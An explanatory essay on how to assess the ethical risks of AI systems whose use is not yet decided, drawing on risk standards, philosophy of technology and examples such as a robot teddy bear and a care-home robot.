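# Assessing the Ethical Risks of an AI System Before Its Use Is Decided

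## What an ethical risk assessment needs to know

An ethical risk assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a structured review of how building or using the system could harm or wrong people. The method comes from safety engineering. Van Vroonhoven writes in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* that structured risk analysis came into use after the Second World War, largely because aviation was growing and people were worried about nuclear power plants. Ethical assessment follows the same procedure but considers deception, loss of privacy and loss of work as well as physical injuries.

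An ethical risk assessment normally starts with a description of what the product will do, for whom and where. AI systems often reach a reviewer before anyone can supply that description. A university group may have only a prototype, and a company may have only a pitch. The developer of a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many tasks and which others can build into many systems, may have a finished product with no particular use. How much a reviewer can still conclude depends on which facts a risk judgement uses and which of those are missing.

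*AI assurance?* (2023), a British survey of assessment methods from the Ada Lovelace Institute, distinguishes risk assessment from impact assessment and audit. A risk assessment considers how likely a system is to have harmful outcomes. An impact assessment explores how the system will affect people or society, including its benefits. An audit is outside scrutiny of the system or the processes around it, usually once the system is in use. The survey found no common vocabulary in practice. For instance, Canada's compulsory risk questionnaire for public bodies is called an "algorithmic impact assessment".

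### The parts of a risk judgement

In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) assessed an imaginary robot teddy bear. The bear recognises its owner's face, shuffles across the floor, tells stories and answers questions through a chatbot that runs on remote servers. It also has a "child minder" mode, which lets parents watch, listen and speak through it from elsewhere. The two roboticists found thirteen hazards, from tripping over the bear to burying it in landfill. One is that the child cannot tell whether the bear is talking by itself or her parents are speaking through it.

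That ambiguity is the hazard, meaning a situation that could lead to harm. To spot it, the reviewers had to know that the bear's design includes two modes that can sound alike. They also had to identify who would be exposed to it, because a hazard does no damage if nobody encounters it. In this case, that person is a young child who trusts the toy. ISO 14971, the international risk standard for medical devices, has a separate term, "hazardous situation", for circumstances in which people are exposed to a hazard.

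An assessment also needs to know how exposure could lead to harm. Winfield and Winkle describe two ways. The child may confide in the bear, believing that no one else can hear, while her parents watch and listen. Or she may tell the bear something she is too embarrassed to tell her parents directly, hoping it will reach them, but nobody is listening. Both stories rest on assumptions about how children and parents behave at home, which can't be derived from the bear's specification.

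Severity is how bad the harm would be. Van Vroonhoven describes scales for bodily injury that run from pain and discomfort to life-threatening injury. Winfield and Winkle admit that there is no agreed way to measure the severity of a hazard such as over-trusting. Cultural differences may also make some people more vulnerable to psychological harm.

A probability of harm needs a denominator. Van Vroonhoven explains that a maker of medical devices can calculate the chance of harm per procedure, per hour of operation or across a whole population, but each of these measures depends on somebody using the device in a particular way. Decision theorists call a decision "under risk" when the probabilities are available and "under uncertainty" when some or all of them are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) adds that almost all real decisions are made under uncertainty, and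 that treating the probabilities as known is a simplification somebody chooses to make. When Winfield and Winkle rate the child's confusion as "high", they are making a judgement about a toy that does not exist, not reporting a frequency. Such a judgement is reasonable in a design exercise.

Their tables have a single column for the level of risk, which they describe as likelihood. There is no column for severity, yet their most drastic recommendation depends partly on it. They recommend removing the child-minder function because parents might come to rely on it and the consequences would be serious.

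Finally, an assessment has to identify who is accountable for the risk. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, borrow three roles from the philosophy of risk: those who decide about a risk, those who benefit from it and those who are exposed to it. One party can hold several roles. With the bear, the manufacturer decides whether the child-minder mode exists, the parents decide when to switch it on and enjoy the benefit, and the child is exposed without having any say. This division affects whether people will accept the risk, even if its probability and severity stay the same. The American edition of ISO 14971, AAMI's *Medical devices—Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), lists involuntary exposure and the vulnerability of the exposed group among the factors that affect how people perceive a risk.

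If the bear is moved to a care home as a companion for residents with dementia, the hazard remains, because the two modes still sound alike. But the hidden listener is now a member of staff, the secrets are different, the person confiding may never be able to understand that there are two modes, and the home's managers make the decisions that parents made before. Nearly everything that follows from the hazard has to be worked out again, because the context of use has changed. The context of use is the task, setting, users, affected people and surrounding safeguards in which a system operates. This is why, in van Vroonhoven's account, a risk analysis starts by writing down the intended use, including the patients, the users and the place.

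### Three definitions of ethical risk

Every risk has the parts described above. Standards bodies and philosophers disagree about what makes something an ethical risk, and the definition a reviewer chooses determines which facts to collect.

IEEE 7000, which ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) reissued as an international standard, is an engineering standard for handling ethical concerns during design. It defines ethical risk as "a risk to ethical values", as quoted by Douglas and colleagues. Risk here means the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", a definition from general risk management, and an ethical value is one that supports a judgement about right and wrong within a human culture. In draft guidance on machine learning in medical devices, ISO (2025) calls this definition of risk useful for organisational or business risk and contrasts it with the one used in health care, which combines the probability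 of harm with its severity.

The contrast matters in practice because an objective always belongs to someone. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate disclosures, reproduces Microsoft's annual report of August 2018, which warned investors that AI products could cause the company "brand or reputational harm" if they proved controversial for their effect on human rights, privacy or employment. The Ada Lovelace Institute ranks "a risk to who?" among the most important questions in any evaluation. IEEE 7000 partly guards against the company-centred reading because the risks it covers are risks to ethical values. But project teams, stakeholder groups and the organisation's leaders choose those values, and they must consider the culture in which the system will operate. A reviewer who does not know where the system will be used therefore lacks information the assessment needs from the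 start.

BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, stays closer to safety engineering. BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), its earlier edition, defines ethical risk as the probability of ethical harm, given the frequency and severity of exposure to a hazard. It defines ethical harm as "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well ...". That edition lapsed in March 2023, but its definition is the one that later literature quotes. The current edition, BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023), also treats ethical hazards as broader than physical ones, including psychological and social hazards. Of the three definitions, BS 8611's depends most on facts about use, because a reviewer cannot estimate the frequency of exposure without knowing the setting.

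It also misses wrongs that cause no harm. Douglas and colleagues use reckless driving to show the difference. A driver who speeds recklessly through a town and hits nobody has not harmed anyone, in the sense of setting back their interests, but has still wronged the people on the pavement by disregarding their safety. A wrong is an action that ignores or undermines something of value in itself, such as respect for persons and their rights, whether or not any damage follows.

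Douglas and colleagues reject the proposal to save a harm-based definition by counting every breach of a right as damage to psychological or social well-being. The proposal hides cases in which a harm occurs without a wrong, or the reverse, and it does not explain what is objectionable about imposing a risk that never materialises. A reviewer therefore cannot settle the ethical question with a clean accident record, just as the driver's luck does not settle whether the speeding was acceptable.

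Douglas and colleagues define ethical risk as the possibility that a stakeholder in an AI system fails to fulfil an ethical responsibility towards another stakeholder. A stakeholder is anyone who can affect the system or be affected by it, including people who never use it. Their example is a robotaxi service in a suburb. Passengers choose to ride, and the company answers to them. Pedestrians and other drivers did not choose the service, and they cannot keep the cars off their streets except by campaigning for a ban. Apart from the limits set by traffic law, the company can expose them to risk as it sees fit. Douglas and colleagues call this relationship domination, and it exists from the first day of service, before any collision.

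This definition requires facts about relationships, some of which exist before anyone has chosen a use. A developer already has relationships with the people whose personal data went into training and with the workers who prepared that data, and Douglas and colleagues count both groups as stakeholders. But the definition provides no way to measure how large a risk is, and two reviewers who disagree about what a developer owes to strangers will also disagree about whether there is a risk.

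| Definition | What is at stake | Facts a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000 | Ethical values | Which values matter, who holds them, and the culture in which the system will operate |
| BS 8611 (2016 edition) | Psychological, societal and environmental well-being | The hazard, the people exposed, how often and how severely, and the resulting harm |
| Douglas and colleagues | Responsibilities between stakeholders | Who decides, who benefits, who is exposed, and what each owes the others |

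A reviewer who wants to catch both harms and wrongs can define ethical risk more broadly, as the possibility that people are harmed or wronged because someone builds or uses a system. But the reviewer then needs the facts in both the second and third rows.

### Which facts may be missing

The use of an AI system can be undecided in several ways. The reviewer may not know what the system will do, who its stakeholders are, or what its implementation requirements are, meaning the input data, equipment, trained staff, human checks and internal rules needed to put it into operation.

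Another example from Douglas and colleagues shows why it helps to distinguish these. A generative AI system designs an attachment for a surgical robot, shaped for one patient and one operation. The system's action is to turn a patient's scan into a design. To run it, a hospital needs the scan, a 3D printer and a surgeon who can inspect the tool before using it. A case study of the system identified eight groups of stakeholders, including the radiologists who make the scans and the fabricators who print the tools. A reviewer who knew only that the system designs surgical attachments would think of surgeons and patients, but probably not of the fabricator, who is put at risk by a flawed design while the developer makes the decisions and gets the benefit. The reviewer would also miss a safeguard, the surgeon's inspection. A reviewer who does not know how the system is implemented can therefore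 overlook stakeholders and judge the system safer or more dangerous than it is.

The teddy bear, at three different points in its supply chain, gives the three cases that reviewers typically face.

The first case is a university group with a research prototype, say a shuffling limb and a program that recognises faces. Reviewers can watch the prototype in the laboratory and identify the volunteers in the study, whom a research ethics committee can protect. Nobody yet knows who would encounter a later product or what that product would need to run. IEEE 7000 offers little help at this stage because, by its own terms, it "does not challenge the ethicality of fundamental research".

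A start-up with a one-page proposal for a talking toy is in nearly the opposite position. It knows that the toy will be used by a child, with parents, in a living room, but it cannot yet say what the toy will do because the designers have not picked the features. It also may not know whether the toy will send the child's voice outside the home. RoboTed was also a product idea, and Winfield and Winkle could assess it only because they first listed five functions and four technical features for it. Most of their thirteen findings depend on that list.

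A developer that supplies a chatbot built on a general-purpose model has a finished system and can test at length what it does. But the stakeholders include the customers of firms that the developer has never heard of, and each firm will add its own safeguards or none. The same model might tell bedtime stories in one product and summarise medical notes in another. ISO/IEC/IEEE concede that IEEE 7000 suits systems with a known context, or at least known typical uses, and "can be less usable" for something generic, such as a computer chip with many applications. The standard becomes applicable to a chat system once someone uses the system for a specific purpose, such as giving medical advice or teaching a language.

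### Collingridge's dilemma

Assessors who wait for missing facts may get them too late to change the technology easily. David Collingridge, who worked in the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people cannot easily predict its effects, because the effects appear only with extensive development and wide use. By the time the effects are plain, the technology has become entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive.

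Removing the bear's child-minder mode at the design stage means deleting a line from the specification. Once families have bought the toy for that mode and planned their evenings around it, removing it requires a recall or a remote update that takes away something they paid for.

The dilemma is sharper for some technologies than for others. Before car makers introduced airbags on a large scale around 1990, safety engineers tested them in simulated crashes with dummies of many sizes, including infants and pregnant women, and adjusted the design in response. Airbags still caused a considerable number of injuries, most of them minor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, engineers then studied real accidents and made such injuries much rarer and less severe. Early testing revealed part of the problem, and engineers were still able to correct the design after airbags were in wide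 use, although some people were hurt first.

People still disagree about whether a reviewer can say anything useful before a system's use is known. Collingridge advised making mistakes easy to correct by introducing a technology in small steps, keeping its design and infrastructure flexible, leaving decisions decentralised, and avoiding designs that prevent learning from mistakes.

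## Whether risks can be assessed before the use is known

Collingridge thought that early assessors know too little to predict a technology's effects. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger claim about AI in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), arguing that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe until someone specifies a setting. If that is true without exception, a reviewer who receives a general-purpose model with no chosen use can only return it unassessed.

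### The argument that safety questions need a setting

A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful attachment or visiting a fraudulent web page. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to one person. But the text of such an email is usually ordinary, such as a note telling an employee that a project deadline is close and asking them to click a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the attacker doesn't have to show the model, so a developer could be sure that a model never wrote a phishing email only by stopping it from writing emails.

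Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most safety questions have no meaning without a specified context, because harm depends on the setting. The same email can be marketing or a crime, depending on whether its link leads to a shop or a fake login page. The facts that distinguish these cases lie outside the model, and an attacker can keep them there. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend placing most defences against misuse outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

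The premise about setting is hard to deny for misuse. A propagandist could use even a model that never produced a false sentence, by having it summarise true news stories and then adding the misleading context separately. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

The premise about missing facts is weaker because it depends on how much of the job the attacker gives the model. If the model only writes one email, that email is the only evidence it has. Narayanan and Kapoor also imagine a system that scans social media profiles, writes the email, takes over the account, steals the data and hides the traces. A model that did all of this would have plenty of evidence of a crime in its input. The attacker could still divide the work into innocent-looking pieces, but would lose some of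 the benefit of automation.

A provider can also collect some of the missing facts. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) accepts that content alone does not determine whether an output is harmful. It proposes that providers verify their users and give only verified users access to specialised knowledge. How the verification would work is still an open problem.

Even if both premises hold, they support a narrower conclusion than the essay's title. They show that somebody must specify a setting to assess risk, and a reviewer can do that without knowing whether the setting will ever exist. Narayanan and Kapoor were part of a larger group that did this when it assessed the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk that releasing such a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. The group judged the added risk low for automated detection of software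 vulnerabilities and substantial for intimate images made without the subject's consent. Those judgements apply only to the models of the time. To reach them, the group had to name a kind of misuse and a point of comparison, but it did not need to know which firms would build which products.

### Exceptions, limits and O'Keefe's reply

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some content is wrong regardless of what anyone does with it. Their main example is AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and they think it is important for developers to train models to refuse requests for it. Another example is copyrighted text that a model has memorised and reproduces.

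An earlier version of the essay also listed intimate images made without consent. The authors withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that the model cannot tell whether the person pictured agreed. Consent is a fact about the setting, so the example supports their rule. They still consider a blanket refusal to generate nudes a worthwhile trade-off, since it gives up far less than a blanket refusal to write emails.

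They also limit the claim mostly to misuse, which for them includes students cheating on homework. They think the argument applies less to bias, accidents and attacks on the model itself. They exclude the harm people suffer from relying on a flawed model for legal or medical advice, and say that studying models makes sense there. They mention an investigation by the AI Democracy Projects, which found that most models often answered questions about the election incorrectly.

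These limits matter a great deal for an ethical review, because many of the risks a reviewer has to consider arise when people use a product exactly as its maker intended. A child who tells a secret to Winfield and Winkle's robot teddy bear, for example, is using it as intended. The essay's argument is weaker for risks of this kind, as its authors acknowledge.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and sometimes on the wider system or the setting where people use it. He added that finding the best place to intervene takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either option don't help.

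A developer can agree that consent decides whether a nude image wrongs someone, and that the model has no information about consent, and still train the model to refuse. O'Keefe rejects only the inference from these premises that defences belong outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor qualify that inference, writing that defences must "primarily" sit outside models and that aligning models is not useless. So the dispute is mainly about where safeguards work best, which a developer with a limited budget needs to know. It does not settle whether a reviewer can judge a risk without knowing the setting, because a developer can sensibly choose a safeguard based on a guess about how people will use the model.

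A critic who denies the premise about setting would need more cases like child abuse material, where the output is wrong in itself. Researchers who study the most powerful models often look for such cases among dangerous capabilities.

### Upstream and downstream safety

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) distinguish two traditions. In downstream safety, engineers assess a system in the setting where it will work, mainly by tracing how one failure causes another. In upstream safety, developers assess what a model can do before anyone has built it into a product, and try to shape its development so that it stays safe.

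The downstream tradition is much older. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces one of its main tools, the safety case, to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The definition in the British defence standard that the paper quotes adds "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". Under that definition, nobody can write a safety case for a model with no application.

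McDermid, Jia and Habli illustrate the point with a humanoid robot that might work in a care home or a factory. They hold that nobody can assess its safety outside the context of the application. In a care home, the robot might help a frail resident out of bed, and a slightly too tight grip could break a bone. In a factory, the same grip would close on a metal part, and the greater danger may be that a worker walks into the path of the arm. A fence can prevent that, but it cannot protect a resident whom the robot has to hold.

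Yet the two assessments share some of their inputs. The robot weighs the same in both buildings, its arm has the same maximum force, and at a given speed and load it needs the same time to stop. An engineer can measure all of this before either customer signs a contract. The engineer can't assess risk from these measurements without also considering a person the arm could hurt, but whoever makes the later assessment will need the measurements.

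Upstream assessors sometimes go beyond reporting measurements. For example, they may make the "inability" argument, which McDermid, Jia and Habli discuss, that the model is not capable enough to cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. This argument still depends on settings, because it has to be true of every realistic one. It can be convincing for a weak model, but it becomes fragile as models improve, because a single realistic setting in which the outcome is possible refutes it.

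Descriptions of dangerous capabilities assume a setting too. Habli and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's definition of one such capability, in which a model can significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats, compared with other means. They observe that the definition treats the model as a public source of knowledge or a search tool. It also assumes that the user has no training and has some other route to the same knowledge. If any of these assumptions changes, the test result may change.

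Habli and colleagues therefore want both kinds of work in one safety case. They propose separate but connected arguments for the general-purpose model, for any model trained for a particular purpose, for the whole system, and for the ethical trade-offs. One of their examples is an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. Its developers can penalise the model in training for recommending a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose pressure is already high. But they can do this only after someone who knows the ward has identified that recommendation as dangerous.

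If assessment waits until the setting is known, assessors may have too little information about the model. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that safety depends on context, and describes it as a property of the whole system. But he also observes that firms deploying a general-purpose model often lack the access to the model and its training and test data that they need to estimate accurately how likely harm is. The developers have that access, but they often deliberately avoid stating a purpose. Unless they examine the model early and record the results, an assessor at a hospital may later know very little about the model, even with a detailed knowledge of the ward where it will be used.

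### The objection to speculation

A reviewer who imagines a setting to assess a model faces a different objection, which philosophers first argued over in discussions of nanotechnology. In the early 2000s, some ethicists were debating immortality and mind-reading machines on the assumption that nanotechnology might make them possible. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, accused them of mistaking a hypothetical future for a present problem.

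Nordmann criticises arguments that start with "if" and a technology that might be possible, then drop the "if", so that the consequences seem to demand attention now. He calls this "foreshortening the conditional". He considers it legitimate to say, for example, that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. He objects when this turns into the charge that anyone who doubts longevity research today is complicit in murder, however remote the chance that the research will succeed.

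Extrapolating from real data can lead to the same error. Paralysed patients with implanted electrodes could spell out words on a screen at 2 bits per minute in 2002 and at 40 bits per minute, about five letters, four years later. In the draft minutes of a workshop, this rate of progress was extrapolated to predict that they would reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that operating a device by concentrating hard and transmitting a thought may not belong to the same line of development, in which case the trend in one can't be extended to the other.

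Nordmann has two complaints that bear on a review. He thinks people who reason this way are gullible, and he thinks ethical concern is a scarce resource, so time spent on incredible futures is taken from present problems. While people discussed thought-controlled machines, for example, doctors were already using deep brain stimulation, which alters patients' movement and mood at the flick of a switch. Nordmann does not object to every forecast. In his account, people worried about global warming asked first whether the trend was real and then what might stop it, and both questions concern the present.

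Later writers have taken up his criticism. *From Nano to Quantum* recounts how Nordmann and his colleague Arie Rip asked for a "reality check" on a technology's promises before any ethical debate about them. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* says that far-fetched examples can be useful in foundational moral philosophy, where they test whether a principle holds in extreme circumstances, provided there is reason to think it should. They are harder to justify in applied ethics, and they do harm if they draw attention away from urgent matters. A project review is a form of applied ethics, and its reviewers have limited time to spend on such examples.

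In *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, De Jong (2025) counts the philosophers Rebecca Roache and Armin Grunwald among those who defend thinking about possible futures. Roache replied to Nordmann that ethicists who avoid speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without guidance. She thinks ethicists should concentrate on whatever is most valuable, rather than judge scenarios by how speculative they are. On this view, an unlikely outcome can deserve preparation if it would be terrible enough.

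Roache agrees that attention is scarce but proposes a different rule for allocating it. Her rule requires some idea of the stakes and the odds, which an early reviewer often lacks, and anyone can imagine a catastrophe large enough to outweigh every present problem. As a compromise, De Jong accepts that a possible catastrophe can justify studying a technology's consequences early, but she also wants some indication that the technology is feasible. Her example is a large quantum computer, which could break current methods of securing information. Nobody has built one large enough, but the threat follows from what such a machine would do, so the people who protect data have reason to study it now.

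Grunwald instead focuses on visions of the future as they exist in the present. People promise and fund them, and the promises influence what people later regard as desirable. Reviewers can examine who is making a promise and on what assumptions, without predicting whether it will come true. For example, if the start-up's one-page proposal for a talking toy calls it a child's best friend, a reviewer can already ask what the founders think a friend does, and whether parents who read the advertisement will expect the same.

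Nordmann's position is closer to this than the dispute suggests. His *If and Then* recommends assessing visions, citing Grunwald, and De Jong notes that Nordmann and Rip later accepted "responsible" speculation. Speculation can also be useful without forecasting anything. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, which looks mainly at computing technologies, argues that speculation brings up values and questions people would otherwise overlook.

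One of Nordmann's own examples supports that argument. In 2007 he listed, as a foreshortened conditional, the idea that growing machine agency would require criminal codes to hold machines responsible. In 2018 a crash involving an Uber self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Discussing in 2007 who should answer for a machine's actions would have been worthwhile, even though a statute drafted then to punish robots would have been little use in Herzberg's case.

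### Research described as "pre-ethical"

Some research is done without a product in mind. De Jong reports that the bioethicist Jeantine Lunshof and the philosopher Julia Rijssenbeek call the earliest phases of technology development "pre-ethical", because the technology is not yet mature enough for genuine ethical analysis.

Lunshof and Rijssenbeek draw on experience in biology laboratories at Harvard. Their model, as Harvard Medical School summarises it, has four steps. Researchers and ethicists first ask "What is it?", then whether the work raises ethical concerns, then what ethical theory implies for its real effects, and finally how to take it through regulation. One of their examples is the biobot, a tiny entity that scientists design by computer and build from animal or human cells. It might count as an organism, a robot or a machine. Until that is settled, it is hard to say whether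 a researcher who damages a biobot has wronged it.

Ethical analysis follows only if the conceptual work shows that the project has reached an "ethical threshold", a phrase Lunshof uses in Boettner's *A model of Collaborative Ethics to guide translational research from fundamental discoveries*. Lunshof and Rijssenbeek still want an ethicist in the project team from the first idea onwards. De Jong mainly disputes the labelling of the conceptual work, which she thinks is already a form of ethics because concepts affect how people come to value a technology.

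The order of the steps also creates a more practical problem. The model places the use of animals, the provenance of human specimens, and privacy and consent in its third step. In the Wyss Institute's *Jeantine Lunshof on Collaborative Ethics*, Lunshof matches that step to the stage at which engineers optimise a technology they have already validated. But a laboratory may need the animals or cells for its first experiment. A university group building a face-recognition prototype needs photographs of faces before the program works, and if collecting them wrongs anyone, it does so at that early stage.

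"Pre-ethical" therefore reasonably describes some questions about a technology's eventual effects, but it is a poor term for how researchers treat people during the research. Nordmann similarly lists issues that are present before any new device appears, such as honesty about what the research can achieve and fairness in dividing research funds.

### Three kinds of question

A reviewer can use these arguments to sort questions by what an answer requires.

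Some questions about an AI system can be answered without knowing how it will be used. Examples are whether the people in the photographs agreed to the group collecting their pictures, whether the model reproduces a copyrighted book word for word, and how hard the robot's hand can squeeze. The answers are use-independent findings, which hold whatever people later do with the system. They may no longer hold if the system itself changes. When a firm retrains the model or fits a stronger motor to the hand, somebody has to test again.

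Other questions can be answered only for a particular setting, which the reviewer can specify. Suppose the humanoid robot lifts residents of a care home with no attendant in the room. A reviewer who knows how precisely the robot controls its grip can judge whether that is acceptable. The conclusion is a use-dependent finding, and the conditions about residents and attendants are its assumptions of use. Writing them out also meets Nordmann's objection, because the finding is still presented as conditional on them. Anyone who later moves the robot to a factory can see that the finding no longer applies.

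The remaining questions are open, meaning that the reviewer cannot answer them until somebody establishes a particular fact, which the reviewer should name. For example, somebody would have to watch residents with the robot for a while to find out whether they come to prefer its company to that of the staff.

Help with biological weapons does not fit neatly into one group. The harm would be severe in nearly every setting, but the risk also depends on how much the model helps. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the relevant information was already on the internet, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, culturing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. They criticised an OpenAI study that compared people using a model with people using the internet, because it tested only the search for information. This is a good objection to that study,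 but how much a model helps with laboratory work has to be tested by experiment, and an answer from 2024 may be wrong for a later model.

The model's behavior in such an experiment does not depend on its eventual use. Concluding that the model endangers the public requires two assumptions, that somebody who wants a weapon can reach it and that it adds to what that person could do otherwise. A wide public release makes access almost certain, while keeping the model inside a secure laboratory makes it much less likely, so strictly speaking the risk does depend on use. But if tests show that the model adds a lot, almost any public release will satisfy the remaining assumption, and a reviewer should not wait for a product plan before raising the alarm. Stating the assumption about access is still useful because it shows that the developer can reduce the risk by restricting who gets access.

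Before the use of an image model is known, a reviewer can establish that it produces convincing nude pictures of a named person. Whether a given picture wrongs that person depends on consent, so the reviewer cannot judge this without assuming something about the use. Child abuse material requires no such assumption, because no setting could make it acceptable.

The developer has to decide what the model will do before anyone makes a request. The decision depends on whether it is worse to refuse an adult who has agreed to be the subject or to help someone humiliate a stranger. A reviewer who thinks helping to humiliate a stranger is far worse can recommend a blanket refusal even when no product is planned. As O'Keefe points out, reviewers can sometimes recommend a safeguard on the model even though they cannot tell which individual outputs would do harm.

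The spelling device for paralysed patients, as it stood in 2006, is a test case for the division because it involves a future that may never arrive. A reviewer can determine whether the patients understood the risks of having electrodes implanted, whatever becomes of the device. Two ethicists whom Nordmann quotes raised the possibility that somebody could store the brain signals and infer anger or sexual arousal from them. Under stated assumptions, a reviewer could also work out what would follow if this happened.

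"Will machines read our minds?" is harder to classify. A reviewer who keeps it as an open question has to name a fact that would help settle it, such as whether the electrodes pick up the content of thoughts that a patient is not trying to send. Researchers could at least design an experiment to test that. A reviewer who can't name such a fact should leave the question out of the assessment.

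## Choosing a method to fit what is known

After sorting the questions about a system, a reviewer still needs to choose a method for answering each one. Ethicists have devised many methods for assessing a technology early, but de Jong found no framework for choosing among them, so she proposed one in which the choice depends on how mature the technology is. This works well for the quantum technologies she applied it to, but less well for AI, because a model can be finished and on sale while most of its uses are still undecided.

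### Outcomes and meanings

De Jong groups the methods into two approaches. In outcomes-oriented ethics, a reviewer describes a future product and its likely effects, then asks whether those effects would be acceptable. In meaning-oriented ethics, the reviewer examines the visions, promises and concepts that people attach to the technology today.

The two approaches lead to different questions about the same project. *Ethics Readiness of Artificial Intelligence* (Adomaitis, Israel-Jost and Grinbaum, 2025) examines an AI program that generates facial sketches for law enforcement. Suppose a witness describes a suspect and the program draws the face. An outcomes-oriented reviewer would ask how often the picture would lead officers to an innocent person, and whether this would happen more to some ethnic groups than to others. A meaning-oriented reviewer might ask whether it is misleading to call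 a picture as sharp as a photograph a "sketch". They would also ask why the project's backers think the police need better pictures rather than more time to interview witnesses, and whether anyone consulted the people whom officers stop most often. De Jong calls the backers "impact-makers", who have the power to shape the vision, and the people stopped "impact-takers", who lack that power but will probably feel the effects.

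To answer the questions about outcomes, a reviewer needs facts about police work, or assumptions in their place. A reviewer needs much less information for the questions about meaning and can ask them about a funding application before anyone has written code, but the answers won't include an estimate of wrongful arrests. The approaches overlap, and de Jong treats them as two ends of a spectrum. For example, a realistic picture might make a hazy memory look like firm evidence. To judge that risk, a reviewer has to consider both what jurors take the picture to mean and what they would do as a result.

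### Ethics Readiness Levels

NASA developed the Technology Readiness Levels, a scale from 1 to 9, to describe how far a technology has progressed. The European Commission uses a version of it in its research funding. De Jong divides the nine levels into three groups and recommends an approach for each.

At levels 1 to 3, researchers observe the basic principles, identify possible uses for them, and run experiments to show the idea is feasible. Nobody knows yet whether the technology will arrive, or in what form. De Jong recommends meaning-oriented ethics at this stage, usually applied to the technology as a whole.

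At levels 4 to 6, developers get the components working together in a laboratory, then test them and demonstrate a prototype in realistic conditions. They learn more about specific devices and possible applications, so reviewers can begin to anticipate consequences. De Jong recommends keeping the meaning-oriented methods at this point and adding outcomes-oriented ones. She thinks methods that combine the two may suit this stage especially well.

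At levels 7 to 9, a prototype runs in its real setting, then the developers complete and qualify the system, and finally they show that it works in ordinary operation. By then it has real effects on people. De Jong thinks assessors should rely mainly on outcomes-oriented methods at this stage.

She calls the resulting scale the Ethics Readiness Levels. "Ethics readiness" means how ready a technology is for detailed ethical scrutiny, and a high level does not amount to approval. A nerve gas in a country's arsenal would have a high level, because a reviewer could examine its effects in detail.

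De Jong places quantum computing and quantum communication at levels 1 to 3 of the scale, and quantum sensing, which uses quantum effects to make better measuring instruments, somewhere between the middle and high levels. For computing and communication, she therefore recommends asking whose ideas drive the work, and observes that a small group of well-funded governments and companies leads it. Sensing is ready for a study of its consequences. Using the scale helped her see that ethicists have instead written mostly about the consequences of quantum computers and have paid relatively little attention to sensors.

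De Jong calls the link between maturity and method a rule of thumb. A reviewer may depart from it, for instance when a possible catastrophe justifies studying outcomes early, but should argue openly for doing so.

Adomaitis and colleagues also use the name "Ethics Readiness Levels", but for a different scale. Their scale has four levels and measures how well a team has built ethical reflection into its design. A questionnaire adapted to the technology and its field of application determines the level, so a team can raise it by improving that reflection. On de Jong's scale, the level rises as the technology matures, whether or not the team has thought about ethics.

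### Technology, artefact and application

De Jong expects that as a technology matures, reviewers will shift their attention from the technology as a whole to particular devices and what people do with them. The philosopher Philip Brey had already distinguished these objects of study in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2012), which defines three levels of analysis. The technology level concerns a family of related techniques, considered apart from any product. The artefact level concerns the products and procedures developed from those techniques. The application level concerns a particular way of using or configuring a product.

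Nuclear technology, for example, is a set of techniques for splitting and fusing atomic nuclei. Its artefacts include reactors, bombs and smoke detectors. With the police program, the technology is image generation and the artefact is the program. Its applications include showing the picture to the public and running it through a database of faces. At the artefact level, a reviewer can see that the program could draw a convincing face from a mistaken description, whoever uses it. Whether a computer then matches that face to a stranger's driving licence depends on the application.

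Brey also describes an application as a situation in which one or more aspects of the context of use are fixed, such as the purpose, the users or the surroundings. As more of these are fixed, a reviewer can identify more specific ethical issues. The reviewer can therefore start work at the application level with only some of the facts.

The level also determines whom to consult. Brey thinks engineers can usually explain everything a reviewer needs to know about the technology itself. For artefacts and applications, he would add technology forecasters, historians and sociologists of technology, and marketing experts, since the engineers who build something may know little about who will buy it.

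Brey considers it safest to look only for issues that will arise in all or most applications of a technology, which he calls the generic approach. For example, scientists developing nuclear energy knew early on that any version of it would produce radioactive waste. Brey accepts that the generic approach is more reliable than forecasting, but he prefers forecasting because the generic approach finds fewer issues and may miss the most important ones. He thinks the issues raised by nuclear weapons, for instance, probably matter more than any objection to nuclear technology as such.

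A large AI model uses electricity whatever people ask it to do, but most of its other effects depend on how people use it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* criticises attempts to predict a technology's effects from its internal properties, because people repurpose new technologies in varied and unpredictable ways. This criticism is sound for most claims about what AI will do to society, but it is weaker against claims about electricity use.

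### Kinds of uncertainty

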